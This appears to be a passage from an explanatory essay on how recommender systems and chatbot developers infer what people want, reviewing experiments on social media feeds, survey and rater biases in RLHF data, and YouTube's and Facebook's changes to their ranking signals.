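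The researchers recruited about 2,000 Americans with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit, they offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from this use over about three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, it stayed 19 minutes a day below the others for the next three weeks and 12 minutes below for the three weeks after that. This suggests a habit, because people without one should have gone straight back to their old level.

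To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave randomly chosen participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, and didn't pay anyone to use it. Someone who trusts her future choices gains nothing by restricting them, but people with the tool cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over about twelve weeks. This is much stronger evidence than a survey in which people say they use their phones too much, because people who set a limit may find an app blocked at midnight when they still want to use it.

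Allcott and his co-authors estimate from these results that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure comes from an economic model fitted to the results, not from a direct measurement. Like the two-system model described earlier, this model treats the choice made in advance as the one that counts. The figure is also an average, and the participants had volunteered for a study of screen time, so they may have been unusually interested in using their phones less.

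Habit alone is weak evidence of harm, because someone paid to practise the piano for three weeks might also keep practising afterwards and be glad of it. The limits people set on their own app use are more informative for a recommender system, because people who restrict an app are rejecting some of their own engagement. But the study doesn't identify which posts or videos caused the excess use, so it doesn't establish that the ranking caused it.

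### Twitter's ranking compared with a chronological feed

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for users with what those users would have seen without it. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They had published their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand (preregistration), which makes it harder to report only the comparisons that worked.

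Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in Twitter's personalised feed. Twitter chose these tweets by predicting engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The extension covered the page while it worked, so participants didn't see the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each participant followed. This chronological feed reflects the participant's choice of accounts, so the comparison estimates what the algorithm adds to that choice.

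Participants then rated all of the tweets, roughly twenty each, in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions its author expressed, the emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

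The table gives the differences between the engagement feed and the chronological feed in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings varied among tweets in the chronological feed. If the ratings were normally distributed, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a randomly chosen tweet from the engagement feed was angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time, instead of 50%.

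| What participants rated | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
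| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The engagement feed made readers feel more of every emotion the survey asked about, including happiness and anger. Milli and her co-authors had expected it to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that companies keep the algorithms that bring users back. The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, also judged the tweets' emotions and politics, so participants' partisan readings of the tweets probably don't explain them.

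The last two rows are the most direct evidence about preferences. People liked the engagement feed very slightly better overall, so the audit doesn't show that they would be happier if Twitter abolished it. But they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's experiments had found that the engagement feed makes people spend more time on the site. So, at least for politics, the tweets that keep people on the site appear to differ from the tweets they say they want.

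This could happen when people argue with tweets. A later audit of X (formerly Twitter) found that the algorithm amplified content that conflicted with many users' values, particularly Democrats'. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm learns from those replies to show them more such posts. The paper acknowledges that no experiment has yet tested this explanation.

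### What ranking by stated preference would cost

Milli and colleagues then used participants' answers to build a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets from the twenty or so available, breaking ties at random. Compared with the engagement feed, this one contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

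However, nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The new feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the engagement feed did, but about as much towards the other side. It also didn't significantly change how tweets made readers feel about either side.

So the stated preferences in this study were also biased. Milli and her co-authors contrast this with earlier research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced users' exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately as well as on impulse. If so, asking people to reflect won't remove the favouritism.

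The problem may arise partly because the pool, half of which came from the engagement feed, had too few civil tweets from the other side. Participants might have welcomed more of them. The researchers also tried breaking ties by putting the less hostile tweets first among those a person wanted equally. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing exposure to the person's own side. It was possible because the question had only three possible answers, which produced many ties.

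The researchers ranked tweets in the third feed by answers that people gave after reading them, but a company would have to predict those answers beforehand. Such predictions can be poor, so both the benefit and the drawback would probably be much smaller in a working version.

The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. They had to read every tweet, including many they would normally have scrolled past. The chronological feed wasn't entirely free of the algorithm's influence, since people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and users may write what it promotes. The audit also covered only a single moment, and nobody used the alternative feeds.

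### Trials that change real feeds

Researchers have since learned to change people's feeds without a company's permission. A browser extension intercepts the posts the platform sends, passes them to a language model for scoring, and displays them in a new order. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X during the 2024 American election campaign. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

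The language model scored political posts on eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and such posts made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw. After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment, which 727 people completed, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own politics.

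Participants rated the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. These estimates are quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the first of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But the two experiments had opposite effects of similar size, as one would expect if hostile posts were the cause. Three quarters of participants also noticed no change in their experience, so probably few gave answers they thought the researchers wanted.

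In surveys placed in the feed, the group that saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger, by about 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by about 4. These effects weren't detectable in the survey after the experiment, so they probably faded quickly. It's unclear whether the change in warmth lasted, because the researchers didn't measure it again weeks later.

The effect on engagement is less clear. In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in visits, time, likes or reposts, and concluded that any effect was probably small. But people with less hostile feeds liked 4.15% of posts, about a sixth less than the 4.96% in the control group. A company would care about a fall of that size, but the experiment was too small to establish whether it was real. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a news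 report on the *Science* version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. These users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements. A company that ranks posts by engagement would therefore have a reason to keep toxic ones, even if nobody at the company wanted them.

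### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest of these trials tested five rankings at once. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, assigned 9,386 people at random to one of the five or to a control group, and changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X together, from September 2024 to February 2025. Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers:

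- "Uprank Bridging" raised posts and comments that software had scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did the same and also lowered insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced political posts with ones that contradicted the usual image of a party, such as a liberal figure taking a conservative position.
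- "Diverse Approval" replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
- "Add News" inserted articles from 95 credible news sources with varied politics, matched to the user's interests.

Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers' broader index of polarization, which also asks about friendships across party lines, fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is tiny for one person. Stray and colleagues say 1.5 degrees is about as much as American polarization usually rises in two and a half years, and point out that a platform could apply such a change to everybody.

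All five rankings were estimated to reduce polarization, but only "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042) and "Add News" (0.044) had statistically significant effects individually. The differences between rankings are too uncertain to say which worked best. Trust in other people also rose, by 1.7 points out of 100. The trial found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The news knowledge result is surprising because "Add News" was meant largely to increase it.

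The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three: polarization, time spent and users' experience. If the rankings did nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive among ten tests at the usual 5% threshold would be about 40%, and the chance of three would be about 1%. The polarization result is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues found something similar with a different method, but the evidence for it would be fairly weak on its own.

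Active time fell by 0.37 minutes (22 seconds) a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The paper's subtitle says polarization fell "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is generous, since two of the three platforms lost time, though the losses were small. The rise on X suggests that its algorithm wasn't maximising time as well as it could have, so a change that is better for society doesn't always reduce usage.

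With the changed rankings, users rated their experience over the previous two weeks slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations overall, 0.068 with "Add News" and 0.064 with "Challenging Stereotypes". Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that news is often upsetting, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced ones that users valued. A company that chose rankings by user satisfaction would probably have rejected "Add News", one of the two rankings with the clearest effect on polarization.

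The researchers chose the goal of these trials. Hardly anyone opens Facebook to feel warmer towards the other party, and some people think their coldness towards it is justified. The results still matter for inferring preferences, because they show that one change can move engagement, satisfaction and a social outcome in different directions.

The effects on health may be even harder to guess. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users for six weeks. They expected this to help, but scores on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 standard deviations. The trial had only 664 participants, and a difference of that size is close to the smallest that such a trial can reliably tell from chance, so it needs repeating. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that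 a more pleasant feed is better for users' health.

### Slow changes and rare harms

Trials like these provide the best available evidence of how changing a ranking affects the average participant over weeks or months. They are weaker evidence of longer-term effects, mainly because they change the feeds of a few thousand people while everything around those people stays the same. If a platform adopted "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" for everyone, politicians and journalists who had built large audiences on outrage would have a reason to write differently, and users would share different posts with their friends. Stray and colleagues expect these reactions to increase the benefit. That seems plausible, but writers might also learn to imitate whatever the software counts as compassion, as they have learned to write misleading headlines.

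People also drop out of long trials. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge collected 16,823 answers to its first survey and 3,739 to its last. The researchers found no sign that the people who left differed from those who stayed, but they could compare only the traits they had recorded. Someone who stopped because the new feed upset her may not differ from the others on those traits.

Rare harms are harder to detect, because an average hides them even when the trial goes well. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable to an eating disorder, and that a new ranking raises their chance of a relapse over six months from 10% to 15%. Among all users, the relapse rate rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups, or 78,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual significance threshold. That is more than eight times as many as took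 part in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and all of them would have to report honestly whether they had relapsed.

If the researchers recruited only vulnerable people, they would need about 1,400. They couldn't ethically add fasting plans to these people's feeds, but they could remove such plans from half the feeds, much as Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts. They would also have to measure relapses through clinical assessments, because people who want to fast might well rate a feed without the plans as worse.

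## Surveys, polls and paid ratings

A company that distrusts clicks can ask people what they want. It can choose whom to ask instead of waiting for volunteers, and it can ask about things that behaviour doesn't reveal, such as regret. But pollsters, who have been at work since the 1930s, have found that people's answers also contain errors, many of them in a predictable direction. Companies that pay people to rate chatbot responses get the same errors.

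### Faults in the answers

Some people answer survey questions without having an opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, a person's answer in one year barely helped predict their answer in another. Answers two years apart matched no better than answers four years apart, which suggests that people weren't gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded in 1964 that many respondents had no view and picked an answer more or less at random. Critics replied that vague questions would produce the same instability in people who did have views, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

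Random answers distort a poll's result however many people respond. Suppose that 20% of people have a real opinion and nine in ten of them favour a policy, while the other 80% choose between yes and no at random. The poll will show 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58% in favour. Adding a "don't know" option can change results dramatically, according to research reviewed in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that chatbot ratings have the same problem.

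The wording and order of questions also affect people's answers. People choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley found that 36% of Americans would let Communist reporters into the country to report the news as they saw it. When the interviewer first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, the figure rose to 73%, presumably because people wanted to be fair.

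Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey asks. In experiments published in 1981, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. They asked a comparable group whether social conditions were more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed. At least 17% of people would therefore have agreed with both statements. People may also say yes by default when a chatbot asks "Was this helpful?"

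People also give answers that make them look good. *Understanding and Increasing Influenza Vaccination Acceptance*, a report on a 2016 American survey, notes that more adults say they have had a flu vaccination than actually have. Some have probably misremembered the year, but people who think they should have been vaccinated also have a reason to say they were. The same motive would lead someone to tell a video service he wants more documentaries when he doesn't.

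### A quarter of a million answers a week

In the best-documented recent failure, two large online surveys gave wrong estimates of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021, mainly because of who answered. Delphi-Facebook, which Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000. The polling company Ipsos asked only about 1,000 people at a time for the news site Axios, but government records of doses later showed that its estimates were more accurate.

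Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, found that by May 2021 the Delphi-Facebook survey overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. The Axios–Ipsos poll was off by 4.2 points. Delphi-Facebook had 250,000 answers, which gives a textbook margin of error of 0.2 points, but its actual error was about 85 times that. Using Meng's formula for error in self-selected data, Bradley and colleagues calculated that Delphi-Facebook was no more accurate than a random sample of about ten people.

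Delphi-Facebook invited Facebook users, few of whom replied, and its weights adjusted for age and sex but not for education or race. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from randomly selected addresses and gives internet access to households that lack it. Unlike Delphi-Facebook, Household Pulse adjusted for education and race, but that wasn't enough to correct its estimates. Vaccinated people were apparently more willing to answer than unvaccinated people of the same age, race and schooling.

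Other surveys had large errors too. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with vaccination records for people aged 18 to 59 and found that 29 were wrong by more than chance would explain, 24 of which were too high. The median error was 9.8 points. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37 points in the Facebook-based survey, which had about 25,000 responses, and 14 points in a designed survey about a tenth of that size. Careful sampling reduces the error considerably, but the remaining error can still be large.

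The Delphi-Facebook team replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can summarise how useful a survey is. They estimated that, for deciding which regions need resources, their survey had an effective sample of thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. This defence is reasonable, because a survey that overstates uptake by 17 points everywhere still gets the difference between two counties right. The bias also cancels when a company surveys users about two versions of a feed, as long as the new version doesn't change who replies. If the new version drives away the users it upsets, measured satisfaction may rise.

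Bradley and colleagues also discuss correcting a survey by weighting it so that the vaccinated share of respondents matches the known share of the population. A company usually can't do this for preferences, because nobody keeps an official record of how many users are glad they watched a video.

### Paying people to compare

Developers who train chatbots with RLHF avoid some of these faults. They hire raters instead of relying on volunteers, and they often ask which of two answers is better, so a rater can't simply agree. Comparisons also avoid the problem that one person's 70 may be another's 50, but they don't record whether either answer was good.

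In the public ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic released in 2022, an answer rated less harmful than another could still be harmful or useless. For the harmlessness part, workers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of two. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the less harmful answers. Only 11.8% were what a developer would hope for, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was dangerous. Another 44.5% were failures, including answers that repeated the question or consisted of punctuation, and the remaining 43.7% were still harmful.

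The workers were right that gibberish is safer than instructions for a crime. How much damage the data do depends on how a developer uses them. Some training methods first teach a model to imitate the preferred answers, then teach it to tell better answers from worse ones. Many of the preferred answers in these data are harmful, so the first stage would teach the model to imitate them. Each comparison also counts the same whether the worse answer was a rude joke or a plan for violence.

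Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether raters have a preference to report at all. They looked for contradictions in two public datasets. In one, PRISM, people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100, and some scored the same answer more than once. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

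Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, in which the rater had no preference, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, a rater might find a neutral reply balanced one day and evasive the next. These proportions don't show how often raters contradict themselves, because the researchers selected only cases in which raters had done so. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could have a stable preference about that kind of content, so a greeting counted as a non-attitude almost by definition.

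The estimates of how common contradictions are vary widely. One table shows contradictions in 20% of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM, while a robustness check with a much larger pool gives about 55%. The larger pool may include different answers to the same question, which a sensible rater would score differently.

The second dataset is from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer each of 150 requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests in it that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its output by changing boron levels and suppressing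 automatic shutdown. The rater seems to have been reacting to the wording. But one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to estimate how often such differences occur in chatbot ratings generally.

### Checking the 18.6%

The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's judgment of whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. To identify these raters, Ghafouri and colleagues used the PluriHarms data. They had three language models sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five requests, they calculated

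inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (expected variance among the same number of that rater's scores picked at random)

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores for requests about privacy are no more alike than her scores for unrelated requests. The researchers treated raters below the median as consistent and those above it as inconsistent. The consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive, which would make inconsistency a bias instead of noise.

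They then simulated a developer with a small budget by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and recording whether most of them scored it above 50. According to the appendix, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 requests compared with drawing from all raters, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11.

The reported 18.7% seems to combine the changes from two opposite filters, 17 and 11 out of 150 requests. If so, a developer who removed only the inconsistent half would see 17 verdicts change, or about 11.3%.

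Even 11.3% is hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline requests, with 64% coming from the middle three of eleven harm levels. When raters are almost evenly divided, small changes in who answers can reverse the majority, so some verdicts might also have changed if the researchers had removed half the raters at random. The appendix doesn't report that comparison.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem, because the requests within a theme range from innocent to dangerous. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every request that mentions self-harm, while another gives 10 to a question about how to keep a relative safe and 95 to a question about methods. The first rater has no variance within the theme, so she counts as perfectly consistent. The second draws the distinction a developer needs, but the ratio makes her look unreliable. This could also explain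 why "consistent" raters appear stricter, because people who give high scores to everything in an alarming theme will also have low variance. A developer who removed the inconsistent raters might therefore train a chatbot to refuse a worried parent who asks how to keep a child safe.

The repeated greeting and the reactor requests are better evidence because they compare a person's answers to the same or nearly the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including such repeats in every dataset, which would add little expense if only a small share of items were repeated. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way would produce better chatbots. They also point out that a consistent rating may not mean what the developer thinks it means. For example, a rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean "comforting".

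Choosing different raters would be of limited help. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and similar traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent. In Li and colleagues' analysis, these traits and psychological measures on their own explained about 2% of the variation in harm scores. Still, more educated raters tended to give lower scores, and people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ones.

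### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

Raters might do better with more time, but time is expensive. If checking a video lecture for errors takes five hours, a company can't collect a million such checks. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tested a cheaper approach, in which a developer collects many quick judgments and a few slow ones and trains software to predict the slow judgments from both. (The first two authors also worked on the program that inferred people's wants from their routes to lunch.)

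Researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In the first, people estimated quantities without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They had 15 seconds to give a probability, another 60 seconds to revise it and then another three minutes to revise it again. In the second, they judged whether statements by American politicians were true. They could search the internet for this task, which had stages of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

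The researchers hid most of the slow judgments from the software during training, to imitate a developer who can collect only a few. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting a person's slow judgment, in percentage points of probability. The predictions come from the method that did best when all the slow judgments were available.

| Task | Always predicting 50% | Training with 3% of slow answers | Training with all slow answers |
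|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating quantities | 37 | 34 | 31 |
| Judging political statements | 37 | 36 | 35 |

The software kept about half of its advantage over guessing when 97% of the slow answers were removed from its training data. This is mildly encouraging, but the advantage was small to begin with, particularly for political statements. The method in the table used only other people's answers to the same question, ignoring who was answering and what the question said. More elaborate methods that tried to learn about individuals generally did worse.

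Evans and colleagues blame the dataset, which they say is unlikely to be a good test of the idea. The slow answers were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Many people answered only a handful of questions, so the researchers couldn't distinguish differences in ability from luck. Four minutes is also very little deliberation compared with five hours of fact-checking. They suggest using tasks in which further work keeps improving the answer and collecting more data from each person.

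Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Oxford researchers, has since shut down the website that collected the judgments. Ought links the project to later work on distillation, which trains fast software to predict the judgments people make with increasing amounts of help.

Estimating the average of considered judgments is easier than predicting each one, and statisticians have a standard method for it. Suppose a million people rate a chatbot's advice immediately and give it 4.4 stars on average. The company picks 1,000 of them at random and asks them to rate it again a month later, after they have followed the advice. If their second ratings average 0.6 stars lower than their first, the company subtracts 0.6 from 4.4 and estimates a considered average of 3.8. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1 star, the margin of error is about 0.06 stars. In *Prediction-Powered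 Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a version that uses a model's predictions instead of the immediate ratings.

This method makes good use of a few expensive answers, because they only have to measure the error in the cheap, immediate ratings. It works however biased those ratings are, but it requires the 1,000 people to reply. If people harmed by the advice have left the service or don't want to discuss it, the correction will be too small. The method also corrects only the average, so it doesn't show who was harmed.

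### Are answers closer to what people would want on reflection?

Hoang conjectured that the answers people give when asked may be closer to their reflective preferences than their behaviour is. Testing this would require measuring what the same people do, what they say when asked, and what they conclude after time, information and discussion. The studies of tweets, ratings and slow judgments each cover only part of this.

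Some evidence is consistent with the idea that asking people a question interrupts their impulses. Twitter users, for example, said they wanted fewer of the political tweets that the engagement ranking chose for them. Evans and colleagues found that people who were confident in their fast answers were less likely to change them when given more time. If the same is true of preferences, a confident answer may be a fair guide to what someone would say after a few more minutes. But their questions had correct answers, and someone can know a fact, such as a whale's weight, without knowing what would be good for them. In a third task, researchers judged how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work. This would have been much closer to recommendation, but too few volunteers took part.

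The evidence against the conjecture is that answers have their own biases, which may not persist on reflection. The same Twitter users favoured their own political side when asked, and if a rater scores the same greeting 10 and then 100, neither score reveals a deeper preference. The conjecture also tends to equate answers with slow thinking and behaviour with fast thinking, but people can answer a survey in two seconds and spend a week choosing a film. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, a critical review of the psychology, finds no solid ground for the common assumption that deliberation produces answers that intuition can't. A company therefore can't assume that people's answers show what they would prefer on reflection.

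Respectable answers to surveys are ambiguous. Someone who falsely says she had a flu vaccination may wish she had, or she may only have guessed what the interviewer would approve of. Hoang proposes using the difference between a person's answers and behaviour to find the direction of their volition. But if a man watches ten hours of cat videos a week and says he would like to watch four, the six-hour difference could reflect both a real wish to watch less and a wish to seem serious, and its size doesn't show how much each contributes.

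The method also depends on a difference between what people read and what they ask for. The woman with an eating disorder both reads about fasting and asks for more of it, so a system that followed Hoang's suggestion would infer that her volition was to fast.

Hoang helped to found Tournesol, a website that puts a version of the conjecture into practice. Contributors choose two YouTube videos and move a slider towards the one they think the site should recommend more widely, or leave it at 50 if they think the two are equal. They can also compare the videos on separate quality criteria. *Tournesol* (2021), the paper that describes the design, argues that comparisons should produce more reliable judgments than rating scales, because people use scales differently and tend to give extreme scores.

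The conjecture may be right, but the comparisons alone can't test it, because reliable judgments aren't necessarily reflective. A test would have to compare contributors' judgments with what they watch and with what they think of the same videos after checking the facts. The contributors are also volunteers who care enough about recommendations to compare videos, so they may think harder than most users and want different things.

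Tournesol contributors also answer an unusual question, which is what a site should recommend at scale. This is closer to voting on public policy than to saying what they want to watch tonight. It helps in judging misinformation, since someone can enjoy a conspiracy video and still think that a million people shouldn't see it. It is less useful for a diet video that suits most viewers and endangers a few. Contributors might mark the video down or recommend it for everyone, depending on whether they know about eating disorders, but they can't use the slider to recommend it only to some people.

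## Records of deployed systems: what happened when companies changed the signal

Several large companies have changed the signal that their software maximises after deciding that the old one rewarded the wrong things. These changes reached far more people than any trial by outside researchers. Most of what we know comes from the companies' own accounts and from internal documents that journalists obtained.

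### YouTube's moves to viewing time and surveys

In 2008, YouTube ranked videos by total views and showed everyone the same "Trending" page, but few people watched the videos on it. It later tailored recommendations to each viewer, and in 2012 it added viewing time as a signal because ranking by clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails. According to YouTube, views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change because it thought viewers were getting more value.

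The drop fits that explanation. A tennis fan who opens six misleading videos before finding the match produces seven views, while one who gets the match first produces one. But views would also fall if the software started to favour long videos, because an hour has room for twelve five-minute videos but only two half-hour ones. YouTube didn't publish satisfaction data from before and after the change, which might have settled the question.

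YouTube next added star ratings from surveys and predicted the ratings of people who hadn't answered. It checks these predictions against survey answers it leaves out of training. This is a proper test for people who answer surveys, but it can't show whether people who ignore them feel differently. The ratings also help YouTube interpret each person's other signals. If someone shares even the videos she gives one or two stars, the software learns to give her shares little weight.

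For topics such as news and science, YouTube lets human judgment overrule all of these signals. Evaluators rate whether videos are inaccurate, deceptive or potentially harmful, with doctors advising on health, and software extends their ratings to the whole site. YouTube began demoting sensational tabloid videos in 2015. This raised viewing time by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with having no limits, so the videos had probably been reducing it.

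In 2019, YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Americans then watched 70% less of these videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. That figure mainly measures how firmly YouTube applied the demotion, and is little evidence of whether viewers were better off.

### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would shift from helping people find relevant content to getting them to interact more with friends and family. He cited research finding that passive viewing was worse for well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and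 staff feared that users would eventually leave.

Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions" and measured it in points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points for how well the people knew each other. Facebook set the weights quickly. CNN Business quotes an internal note about how to use science to choose them "in a little over one month", although the company says it drew on a significant amount of research and tested various versions.

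A comment earned points whether it was friendly or angry. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people say received 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, with many commenters criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At 30 points each, these would have been worth as much as 870,000 likes before any multipliers. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that divisive posts like this one were spreading while BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about self-care and animals struggled. He had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had just fallen by 13%, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously.

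By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. In tests in August 2018, time on the site fell, as Facebook had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had got worse.

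Political parties also adapted their posts to the new ranking. One Polish party estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%, and Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks got the most engagement. Parties may have an incentive to blame Facebook for their own negativity, but several in different countries made the same complaint.

Facebook's own tests are better evidence. Facebook ranked posts higher if it predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on or share them. In tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. But according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg wouldn't extend it to other topics if it caused a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", the flawed measure that the change was meant to correct.

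The angry reaction had a similar history. In Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post investigation, internal documents trace its weight over four years:

| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

Facebook had reasoned that an emoji takes slightly more effort than a like and so shows a stronger response. But a strong response can be negative. Zuckerberg once told a user that people could use the angry reaction to show they disliked something, but using it made Facebook show more posts of that kind. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts.

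Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Post's headline because all of the new reactions, including "love", had the same extra weight. The criticism is fair. A 2020 document listed 429 million angry reactions a week and 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have produced only about 3% as many points as likes did. But their effect was concentrated in the posts that drew them. A post with 1,000 angry reactions and nothing else would have scored the same as one with 5,000 likes.

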